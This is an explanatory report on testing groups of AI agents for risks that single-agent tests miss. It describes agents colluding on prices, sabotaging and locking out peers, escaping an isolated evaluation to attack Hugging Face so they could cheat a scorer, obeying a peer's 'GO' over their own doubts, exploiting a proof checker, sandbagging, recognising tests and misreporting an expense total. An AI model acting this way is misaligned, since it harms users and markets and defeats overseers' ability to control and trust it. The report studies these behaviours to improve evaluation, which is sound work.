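P(at least one accepts) = ρp + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

| | At least one accepts | All four accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent agents (ρ = 0)** | 34% | 0.01% |
| **Partly correlated (ρ = 0.5)** | 22% | 5% |
| **Identical responses (ρ = 1)** | 10% | 10% |

Correlation makes it less likely that at least one agent accepts but up to a thousand times more likely that all of them do. So it reduces the risk of a harm that takes only one bad agent, such as leaking a customer's address, and increases the risk of a cartel that needs all four sellers. It also weakens any system in which copies check one another's work. Three independent reviewers that each miss 10% of errors would all miss the same error 0.1% of the time. If they all missed the same errors, that would rise to 10%. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from a different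 family.

An evaluator can estimate ρ before letting any agents interact. An average failure rate of 10% could mean that each copy fails at random, or that every copy fails in the same tenth of the scenarios. To find out, the evaluator runs two copies separately through each scenario and records how often both fail. If that share is p₂, then

ρ = (p₂ − p²) / (p(1 − p))

With p at 10% and p₂ at 5.5%, ρ is 0.5.

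Anthropic found copies acting alike in experiments it published in August 2026. When 30 agents started work on the same software project at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their version of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Another group shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and the agents flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

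Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. So the evaluator should give each copy of the seller agent different instructions and sales records, as real shops would. Otherwise the test will probably overstate the correlation.

### Price-fixing without messages

Anthropic also put groups of three to eight agents into a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. These sellers have a strong incentive to undercut each other until the price is close to 10.

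When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded by reading a public list and matching each other's prices to the penny.

Game theory explains how they could do this without talking. Suppose n sellers share a total profit of M per round at some high price. A seller that undercuts the rest slightly can take nearly all of M once, but earns nothing afterwards if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost. With later rewards discounted by γ as before, keeping the price high is at least as profitable when

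(M/n) / (1 − γ) ≥ M, which means γ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight, so larger groups have to care more about the future to sustain collusion. The sellers only need to see each other's prices and expect retaliation.

Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because honest competitors with identical costs would also end up charging the same price, just above 10. Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were, how many markets it ran or which model it used, so its results show that collusion can happen but not how often.

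To test the seller agent for collusion, the evaluator should compare prices with costs and then replace one seller with a script that cuts its price for a single round. If the other sellers punish the cut and then return together to the old high price, that is much better evidence of collusion than high prices alone. The evaluator can also hide individual prices and show the agents only last week's average. If prices then fall towards cost, the agents were probably using the individual prices to coordinate.

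### Conflicting instructions

Copies of a model can also come into conflict because their users want different things. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies had information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began sabotaging each other. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the machine and disguised their own work. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent forced the others out or the conflict was never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many successful truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide.

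The 98% figure describes how the runs ended, but some of those runs were hostile earlier. In some, a Mythos 5 agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action faster. Evaluators should therefore record every act of sabotage as well as the final outcome.

A truce can also be bad for the users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned what their own users had asked for. Asking the users before the contest would have been better.

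A test with one agent could not have shown any of this, because the agent would have had nobody to fight. The evaluator could run a similar test by telling two copies of the seller agent to become the exclusive local supplier of the same product. The evaluator should record how long the copies take to realise that their instructions conflict, what they do to each other before then and whether they tell their users.

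### When a group finds more than separate agents

To measure what coordination adds to a group's capability, we need to know what the same agents can do separately. Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities shows how much the estimate depends on this comparison.

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search for vulnerabilities. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were real and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. The group therefore found about 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens and the independent agents 3.2, so coordination appeared about three times as productive per token.

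However, roughly half of the group's finds were outside the areas where the independent agents had been told to look. Counting only the shared area lowers the group's rate to about 4.9 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. This seems fair, because the independent agents made only 21 finds, so their true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 5 per million tokens.

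Unlike the independent agents, the agents in the group could talk to each other and choose where to search. Independent agents that could also choose where to search might have found just as many vulnerabilities. But the group did develop its own tools, and its members specialised in different kinds of vulnerability. The group missed 9 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, so an attacker could benefit from using both methods.

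Anderson argues that real attacks probably benefit more from coordination than this search did. A group can do more before defenders respond, and one agent may use another's discovery to decide where to look. Two groups with the same success per token can therefore pose different risks if one finishes in an hour and the other takes a week. The evaluator should report results by time as well as by tokens.

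### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of a group of agents getting out of control began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult cybersecurity tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model the company had no plans to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they turned a shared software service into a message board and used weaknesses in that service to reach the internet.

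METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the evaluation scored their answers, so that they could make cheating look legitimate.

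The attack was an attempt to cheat, but it could not have improved most of the agents' scores. These agents already had the correct answers and thought the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version had no such check.

The agents divided the work, and some acted as coordinators. They developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans, and after a case of mistaken identity some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Some also gave up their own chance of success to help the others. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't learn how the scorer worked from its own submission. Several agents arranged for others to receive that information after their own runs ended. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even in a very long run. But coordination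 often broke down, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied.

Tests on single agents could have revealed some of the warning signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An evaluator could have given one agent an impossible task and watched whether it gave up or cheated. After the incident, OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had increased during one of the model's training runs.

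Testing an agent alone cannot show whether it will obey its peers. One agent hesitated because it recognised that harming a real system was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. A single-agent test could have recorded only the hesitation, making the model look safer than it was.

Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack grew, more than 90% soon joined in. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so we can't assume it could have converted the same share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. OpenAI quotes agents that left because they thought the attack was unethical, and describes some that tried to stop the transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts very rarely changed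 what agents did.

OpenAI believes that training its models to work in teams contributed to unauthorised communication between agents. Its technical report suggests that agents generalised from working with subagents through an official tool to collaborating when the tool was unavailable, and that further training reinforced the habit. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Anderson calls the cause "subagent training" and says OpenAI thinks it led agents to defer to one another.

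This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI reached it by reviewing the agents' reasoning afterwards, and METR's investigation did not cover the role of training. OpenAI also identifies other causes, including rewards for cheating, impossible tasks and very large reasoning budgets. The incident alone can't show how much each contributed.

### Agents that reported their peers

Two months later, Google DeepMind published an experiment in which far more of the agents objected. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues ran 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the technology site tbreak. The agents had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They could use a public message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs.

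The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agents genuinely solved 37 problems in just under an hour. Then one found a flaw in the checker that made false solutions look valid. The system automatically added each accepted solution to the library, so other agents could copy the exploit. Within 27 minutes, the checker had accepted solutions to the remaining 34 problems.

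The researchers had not set out to study cheating, but they sorted the agents by how they reacted to it.

| Response | Agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated without first refusing | 9 |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5 |
| Objected or reported the cheating | 24 |
| Never noticed | 62 |

The overall cheating rate of 14% understates how tempting the exploit was, because most agents never learned about it. Of the 38 that did, 14 (37%) cheated and 24 (63%) objected. The rules also put pressure on honest agents, since only the first to submit a solution got credit for it. Import AI (2026) quotes an explanation that some agents started cheating after repeatedly losing problems they were trying to prove properly.

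The objectors warned other agents, filed complaints and proposed repairs, and at least one stopped working in protest. Their complaints had no effect during the run because nobody read them at the time. In *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, skybrian quotes the paper's description of the complaint channel as a log that the researchers analysed afterwards. The prompt also included a threat of "zero credit" for cheating, but agents could see from the library that cheating worked, and one called the threat a bluff.

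The researchers point out that the communication channels that spread the exploit also let honest agents discover it and warn others. Cutting off communication might therefore prevent some cheating, but it would also make any remaining cheating harder for agents to catch. A public warning may also teach the exploit to agents that hadn't seen it.

The two cases differ in too many ways to show that Gemini agents are more honest than OpenAI's. In DeepMind's experiment, the library was an official part of the environment, so honest agents came across the cheating while doing their normal work. In OpenAI's evaluation, agents mostly found the board while already trying to cheat. The tasks and instructions also differed, and one Gemini agent guessed that the problems were a test of its alignment, which may have affected its behaviour.

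The Next Web reports that the cheating and the objections appeared again in independent runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The exact percentages may still depend on this setting.

### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

Anderson argues that groups acting outside their instructions will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is more likely to get stuck working alone and recruit others. If agents in a group sometimes pick up new goals, the agents with the most ambitious goals have the most reason to spread them. And if developers or accidents keep breaking up such groups, the most persistent and secretive groups will survive.

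He admits that the Hugging Face incident gives mixed evidence. Agents did seek help after getting stuck, as he would predict. But the group kept to the modest goal of passing an evaluation, even after gaining access to far more than most of its members needed.

An agent can also get stuck without being ambitious. No model had ever solved most of the tasks on the board, and some were probably impossible, so groups may tend to form around broken tasks even when their goals are modest. After OpenAI unknowingly wiped the board, new agents in new runs rebuilt it. Anderson cites this as an example of persistence, but the model's habits may have persisted rather than the goals of a surviving group.

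An evaluator could test the argument by varying difficulty and ambition separately. Some agents would get a small but impossible task, such as finding an invoice that doesn't exist, and others a large but achievable one, such as doubling a shop's sales. If the agents with the impossible task do most of the recruiting, difficulty matters more than ambition. To test whether goals spread as Anderson expects, the evaluator could plant one modest goal and one ambitious goal in each group, have scripted agents promote both equally often, and count how many other agents adopt each.

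### A protocol for the seller agent

The evaluator needs to change one feature of the group at a time. If a larger group also has more channels and a different mix of models, any of these changes could explain a difference in its behavior.

| What to vary | Settings | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| **Group size** | 2, 4, 8 and 16 sellers | Whether collusion or sabotage grows, fades or suddenly appears |
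| **Model mix** | All copies, half copies, or one copy among other companies' models | Whether the failure depends on the agents being alike |
| **Channels** | No contact, public prices only, or private messages as well | Which channel the failure needs, and whether agents create one of their own |
| **Response to reports** | Nobody answers, or a person investigates and can impose penalties | Whether agents report more, and whether reporting stops the problem |

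Results from small groups may not hold for large ones. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together, and the proportion of their code changes that were merged into the shared version fell as the groups grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most of the conflicts, but mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. The evaluator should therefore look at the trend across several group sizes rather than assume that 16 agents will perform twice as well or do twice as much harm as eight.

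For each harmful task, the evaluator also needs baselines with the same total budget, tools and search area. Suppose the task is to find out a rival's secret cost using 8 million tokens. The results below are invented.

| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent with 8 million tokens | 20% |
| Eight separate agents with 1 million each, counting any success | 34% |
| Eight agents with 1 million each and a shared board | 60% |

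The middle figure is what we would expect if each of the eight agents had an independent 5% chance of success, since 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34. Replacing one long attempt with eight separate ones therefore adds 14 percentage points, and contact between the agents adds another 26. An evaluator who left out the middle arrangement would attribute all 40 points to coordination.

To measure how bad behaviour spreads, the evaluator can plant a scripted seller that proposes a minimum price, and choose at random which markets get the proposal. If 40% of sellers raise their prices after receiving it, but 15% do so in otherwise identical markets without it, the proposal increased the share by 25 percentage points. Random assignment avoids the problem in the Hugging Face case, where agents that were already cheating were the most likely to find the board. The evaluator should also count how many other agents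 each new adopter recruits. The practice will keep spreading until few agents are left to recruit if the average stays above one, and will usually die out if the average stays below one.

Resistance is the share of agents that learn of the proposal and refuse it, including after they see others profit. Reporting needs a separate score because an agent can refuse without telling anyone while the cartel goes ahead without it. The evaluator should record whether the agent tells its peers or a person, how quickly it does so and whether the report is accurate. The test should also include some markets where prices rise for innocent reasons, to check whether the agent makes false accusations.

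Agents in the same market influence each other, so 400 sellers in 100 markets of four don't provide 400 independent results. If the correlation between sellers in a market is 0.5, they provide about as much information as

400 / (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5) = 160

independent sellers. For the same reason, one run with 100 agents is closer to a single observation than to 100, and the evaluator should repeat it several times.

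Large groups also produce more text than people can read. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, although agents based on the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. An evaluator should use a different model from the one the agents are based on to read the transcripts, and have people check a random sample.

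The test also needs strong isolation and a person who can stop it immediately, since OpenAI's incident began in an evaluation that was supposed to be contained. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents also ran without the normal product safeguards. In later tests, using the production instructions and software reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases. The evaluator should therefore test the seller agents without their safeguards to learn what the group can do, then repeat the test with the exact instructions, permissions and monitoring the company plans to deploy.

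## Finding out what the multiplayer training added

If the seller agent misleads rivals or organises cartels, it may have learned to do so from human text before it entered its training market. The company needs to find out where the behaviour came from, because it can change its training game but may have no control over the model it started from. Knowing this also helps the company decide whether other agents trained in the same game need the same tests.

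To separate the effect of the training, the evaluator runs identical tests on versions of the agent that had different training.

### A control that trains without co-players

Suppose the evaluator tests the agent in negotiations outside the market, such as renting a warehouse. A test counts as a success if the agent gets a better deal by making the other side believe something false. The starting model succeeds in 12% of tests, and the finished seller agent in 30%. These figures, like all those for the seller agent, are invented.

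The rise of 18 points may not be due to the co-players. Any long course of training on prices and sales could make the model better at arithmetic or at keeping track of a negotiation. So the company takes another copy of the starting model, gives it the same amount of training without co-players, and finds that it succeeds 18% of the time. The estimated contribution of the co-players is

(30 − 12) − (18 − 12) = 12 points

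Both copies began as the same model, so the 12% cancels out and the estimate is 30 − 18. The starting score is still worth measuring because it shows the model could sometimes deceive people before it was trained in the market.

Deciding what the control should do during training is harder. In a market without rivals, it would read different text and earn different rewards, so it would differ from the seller agent in many ways at once. A better option is to replay rivals' prices and messages from recorded games. The control sets its own prices and simulated buyers respond to them, but the rivals never react. Psychologists use a similar design, called a yoked control, to separate the effect of an event from the effect of having caused it.

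The control may still learn something about predicting competitors from the recorded rivals, so the 12 points measure only what the agent gained from rivals that react. That may be less than it gained from having rivals at all. Comparing the agent with a control that only served customers and managed stock would capture more of the total effect, but their training would differ in more ways.

The estimate also depends on both copies getting the same number of training updates and a similar amount of text. Their rewards should vary by similar amounts too. A control that earns the same profit whatever it does will learn little, which would make the co-players look more important than they were. The test negotiations must be new to both copies, the prompts must be identical, and the graders shouldn't know which copy they are scoring.

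Luck also affects the result. With 200 negotiations per version, the margin of error on the 12-point difference is about 8 points either way. More negotiations would reduce it, but they wouldn't reduce the effect of luck in training. Suppose the company runs each kind of training three times. The multiplayer agents score 22%, 30% and 38%, and the controls score 16%, 18% and 20%. The averages still differ by 12 points, but the margin of error is now about 18 points, so the co-players may have added nothing. An evaluator with one run of each kind can measure the difference between those two agents, but can't tell much about what agents usually learn from the game.

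### Checkpoints, inside and outside the game

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. The evaluator can test several checkpoints to see when a skill appeared, then look for what changed at that time.

| Share of tests in which the agent misleads the other side | Start | Halfway | End | Control at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside the market** | 15% | 55% | 62% | 24% |
| **Outside the market** | 12% | 17% | 30% | 18% |

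In this example, the agent learned to mislead rivals in the market mainly during the first half of training. Its success at misleading others outside the market rose mainly in the second half, when its market results were barely improving. The company could look for a cause in the second half, such as a wider range of products, and might consider deploying the halfway version. An evaluator who tested only inside the market would have seen little reason to prefer that version.

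The evaluator should also test a harmless skill, such as reaching an honest deal that suits both sides. If the score for that skill also rises 12 points more than in the control, the co-players probably made the agent a better negotiator in general. The extra deception would still be a risk, but the company couldn't assume that removing the opportunities to lie would prevent it.

Checkpoints should cover every stage of training, including any stage where the model imitates examples. Hua and colleagues' buyer began inventing market prices more often during that stage. A result from one checkpoint may not describe the model that people end up using. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of online notes on the company's tests, an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview was "substantially more aggressive" in Vending-Bench Arena than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That comparison alone doesn't show how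 later training changed the behaviour, if it did. Before training begins, the evaluator should ask the company training the model to save checkpoints, since nobody can recover unsaved ones afterwards.

### Removing one part of the game

The control shows whether reactive co-players mattered, but not which feature of the game caused the effect. To find that out, the company can train further versions, each in a game with one feature removed.

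| Training market | Success outside the market | Drop from the full market |
|---|---|---|
| **Full market** | 30% | |
| **No private messages** | 19% | 11 points |
| **Rivals' costs made public** | 20% | 10 points |
| **Rivals' policies frozen** | 24% | 6 points |
| **New rivals every round** | 29% | 1 point |

The drops in the last column add up to 28 points, but the whole effect was only 12, so they can't be read as each feature's share of it. Lying about costs requires both a secret cost and a way to send a message, so removing either one takes away most of the opportunity. A drop can also understate a feature's effect. If two features can each teach the same skill, removing only one changes nothing, and both look harmless. The evaluator can check for this by removing pairs of features.

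Four features already give 16 combinations, and each needs its own training runs. The company could try them on a smaller model first and repeat only the most informative ones at full size, although a small model may not learn a skill that a larger one would.

### Anthropic's removal of business training

The nearest public case is a change that Anthropic made between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In its May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had shown the same kinds of misconduct as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

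Most of the misconduct went away after Anthropic removed the training. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and found none of the other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether someone might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised its main drinks prices by about 34%. Anderson writes that the behaviours "disappeared", which is too strong because some price fixing continued.

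Opus 4.8 was also worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. This makes sense if the same training had taught Opus 4.7 both to recognise tricks and to use them. Anthropic attributes the weaker results to the model being easier to scam and worse at negotiating, and says it is working on training that improves business skills while keeping the model ethical.

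But the missing training can't explain everything. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it filled its working memory sooner and had to compress its notes more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forgetful. At a lower setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Some of its good behaviour might also have come from this forgetfulness, because an agent that often leaves its own machine mostly empty would struggle to control a rival's supplies.

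Opus 4.8 was also more honest than Opus 4.7 on most measures in about 2,600 automated investigations across many kinds of situation. These results could mean that the business training had made Opus 4.7 less honest everywhere, or that Anthropic improved other parts of its honesty training at the same time.

Opus 4.8 may also have been more suspicious of tests. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked the models to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, Opus 4.8 was right 79% of the time and Opus 4.7 68%. Andon Labs noticed that when Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical in the simulation, it seemed to do so more to avoid punishment than because the action was wrong. But Anthropic found that suppressing the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness changed its behaviour only modestly, so suspicion probably isn't the whole explanation.

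It is also unclear how much we can learn about multiplayer training from this case. In its explanation, Anthropic doesn't say whether the adversarial agents were scripted scammers, fixed models or co-players that learned alongside Claude. Anderson uses the case to illustrate the dangers of competitive training, but he also writes that, according to public information, AI labs are training only subagents. The explanation also doesn't cover Opus 4.6, which misbehaved in similar ways. If Opus 4.6 never had the business training, that training can't be necessary for the misconduct. Anthropic says it monitors the effects of different training environments, so it may have run a controlled comparison internally, but its explanation includes no figures from one.

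### Fable 5 and the return of misconduct

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 twelve days after Opus 4.8, and some of the misconduct returned. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model that proposed price-fixing, but it finished behind both. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it later in the same run.

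In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models had the same tendency to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 10% of the time, so these runs are suggestive but not conclusive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs adjusted for this and found that the share of Fable 5's emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

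Fable 5 is a new and more capable model, so the return of the misconduct is weaker evidence that the removed training caused it than it would be if Anthropic had restored that training and changed nothing else. In its general alignment assessment, Anthropic rated Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. The Arena results may therefore reflect a problem that mostly appears when agents compete.

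Different kinds of misconduct have also appeared and disappeared separately. TechFeed reports that Opus 5, which followed in July, made no false promises of refunds, but ignored complaints that deserved refunds and falsely told suppliers it had better offers. A single misconduct score could hide a training change that reduced one kind and increased another.

To run the experiment cleanly, the company would train several copies of one starting model with the business environments and several without. It would test them all at the same effort setting, then give the second group the training it had missed. It could also separate the practice at resisting scammers from the training in making money, to find out whether the former causes dishonesty on its own.

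### Large changes without any training

Even a clean experiment can exaggerate what training added if the evaluator doesn't try hard enough to get good performance from the starting model. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) showed that a short set of instructions can greatly change an agent's results.

In the Bidding Arena, two agents compete for a client's contract in 50 scenarios. Each bidder has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and deadlines, and the client sees only what the bidders claim. GPT-4o plays both the client and an auditor, which can read the private profiles and counts false claims. After a session, the agent reflects on what happened and rewrites its own instructions once, without any change to its weights.

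All six models won far more contracts afterwards. The table shows the results for three of them when the instructions allowed deception.

| | Contracts won | Sessions with a falsehood | False claims per session | Turns with deceptive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-Max-Preview** | 12% → 56% | 94% → 98% | 3.88 → 3.82 | 70% → 82% |
| **GPT-5** | 8% → 46% | 98% → 96% | 3.58 → 3.84 | 78% → 86% |
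| **Grok 4** | 10% → 42% | 90% → 90% | 3.42 → 3.84 | 50% → 64% |

Even when the instructions didn't mention deception, every model Ying and colleagues tested told at least one falsehood in 84% or more of its single-turn bids before any reflection. So deception didn't emerge during the experiment, contrary to their conclusion that competition makes it emerge spontaneously as an evolutionarily stable strategy. Deception may have intensified, since the share of turns with deceptive content rose for all six models, but the other measures are mixed. Ying and colleagues write that Qwen's deception intensity rose, but their table shows a slight fall.

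Qwen's success rate more than quadrupled while how often it lied barely changed, so most of the gain probably didn't come from lying more often. Qwen may have told more convincing lies, or it may have learned to answer the client's request more directly. It could help here too to have a control group of agents that rewrite their instructions after a session without a competitor, since any gain they made couldn't be due to competition.

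The comparison with honest strategies is also hard to interpret. When Ying and colleagues steered the reflection towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, but the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from it, compared with about 3.7 under neutral reflection. Either the agent wasn't honest or the auditor was counting something other than lies, so the wins may not show that an honest strategy can succeed.

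Rewriting an agent's instructions once can't show whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if a few players using any other strategy T can't spread among players using S. If u(S, T) is what S earns against T, this means that either u(S, S) > u(T, S), or u(S, S) = u(T, S) and u(S, T) > u(T, T). To test this, the evaluator would need to put a few honest sellers into a market full of liars, let the more profitable strategies spread over many rounds, and see whether honesty died out. The buyers should remember who cheated them, because Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their arena may not capture the long-term effects of reputation.

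The experiment is still a useful warning about baselines. Qwen gained 44 percentage points from a single rewrite, far more than the 12 that the seller agent gained from its co-players. The evaluator should therefore let every version of the seller agent write itself a strategy note before the test. If the starting model then succeeds 25% of the time, the control 27% and the multiplayer agent 33%, the co-players seem to have added 6 points instead of 12. The other 6 would have come from knowledge or willingness that a note could supply.

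Reflection also changed how much of their deception the agents admitted. After neutral or honesty-guided reflection, they admitted all the deception that the auditor found. After reflection that encouraged deception, Gemini admitted only 67% and Qwen 70%. Ying and colleagues interpret this as self-deception, but an agent that has just adopted a strategy of misleading people might also be misleading the researchers. Either way, surveying the agents before and after training could show less lying when the agents had only become less likely to admit it.

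### Whether skills from games carry over

Research on transfer from games has mostly measured reasoning. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on simple zero-sum games, including a simplified poker, and reported that they got better at mathematics and general reasoning. *MARSHAL* also reported gains in multi-agent reasoning. Neither result shows that bluffing transfers, because a model can learn to calculate expected values from poker without becoming more deceptive in conversation. A base model can also score higher on a mathematics test just by learning to finish its answers in the expected format, so these studies need controls as much as the seller agent does.

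But social training can also fail to carry over to a new game, and can even damage a skill in the game the model is playing. The Llama model got worse at Decrypto after theory-of-mind training, and Sarkar and colleagues' model lost its ability to identify imposters.

For the seller agent, the evaluator can arrange the tests by their distance from the training market.

| Test | Control | Multiplayer agent | Difference |
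|---|---|---|---|
| **Same market, new products** | 22% | 51% | 29 points |
| **Renting a warehouse** | 18% | 30% | 12 points |
| **Misreporting its work to its own user** | 12% | 13% | 1 point |

This would suggest that the agent learned something about misleading a negotiating partner and applies less of it in less similar situations. The last row is only weak reassurance, because with 100 tests per version its margin of error is about 9 points, so the training could have raised misreporting by as much as 10 points without the evaluator noticing. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take more than 900 tests per version.

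## Deciding what a result shows before deployment

If the seller agent almost never lies, makes threats or forms cartels in these tests, it may be safe to release. The same result could also occur because the evaluator failed to bring out what the agent can do, the agent recognised the tests, it does harm too rarely to show up in a few hundred games, or the model that graded the games missed the harm. The evaluator can and should check for each of these problems before the company relies on the result.

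### Skills that the test didn't bring out

A low score on a capability test is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability if a better prompt would have raised the score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could tell real data from synthetic copies. Anthropic reports that when AISI used better prompts, Opus 4.8's score rose from 79% to 86% and Opus 4.7's rose from 68% to 72%.

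A prompt that suits one model may also fail with another. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognise evaluations, choosing a separate set of questions for each model from a list of 20. Using one fixed set for every model lowered the AUROC, the score used earlier for deception probes, by up to 0.08. They chose the questions on some transcripts and tested them on others, because the best of many combinations scores well partly by luck.

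The table shows three ways to elicit more from the seller agent.

| Method | What the evaluator does | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger prompts** | Tells the agent to win by any means, tries many wordings and lets it write itself notes | Skills that the agent refuses to use, or can't use without tools |
| **Better tools** | Gives it price records, a calculator, more time and several attempts | Skills that it would need practice to combine with the tools |
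| **Fine-tuning** | Trains a copy to succeed at the test, or to stop refusing | Skills for which nobody has good examples or a clear reward |

Suppose the agent misleads a wary rival in 5% of games when told only to make a profit, 20% with the best prompt, 30% with tools as well, and 45% after fine-tuning. (All figures for this agent are invented.) The rate rose at every step, so 45% may not be the limit. The evaluator should continue until further effort adds little.

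Fine-tuning can also teach a skill the agent didn't have. To check, the evaluator can give the same tools and fine-tuning to the starting model, which never played the market game. If the starting model reaches only 15%, the seller agent had already learned something useful. If both reach 45%, the market training probably added little. Either way, the 45% matters if customers will be able to fine-tune the agent. If they won't, 30% is a better guide to what they could get from it.

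Refusals need separate treatment because an agent that refuses a task may still be able to do it. For its tests of online influence campaigns, Anthropic used both the final Opus 5 and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The final model refused, so only the helpful-only version's result is evidence about skill. That version tried the task and remained well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself.

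An agent might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Better prompts may not help if the agent is failing deliberately. Fine-tuning is a stronger check, since it rewards the agent only for doing well, but it can fail too. The evaluator should suspect sandbagging if the agent fails easy tasks while passing harder ones of the same kind, or if its score is far below what its other skills suggest. Anthropic had a model look for signs of sandbagging in 850 transcripts from dangerous capability tests of Opus 5, and generally found none that would have affected the results. This is useful evidence, but the audit covered only what Opus 5 wrote.

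### Tests that the agent recognises

Current models are good at recognising tests when asked. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, a model would rank the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model in each of the three companies' families beat the older ones. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

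It is harder to measure how often models think, unprompted, about being tested. In AISI's tests of Opus 5, which Anthropic published, the model could pick out the real data 95% of the time when asked, but it mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs of one evaluation and 2.8% of another. AISI attributes these low rates mostly to more realistic test environments.

Models can recognize that they are being evaluated without saying so, as Anthropic acknowledges of Mythos 5. In one case, an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 was auditing expenses, and nothing in the prompt mentioned a grader. A tool that translates a model's activations into short descriptions produced the phrase "maybe the grader is lenient". The model then reported a total that counted one receipt twice, without the note it had planned to include. Anthropic found no mention of a grader in the visible text.

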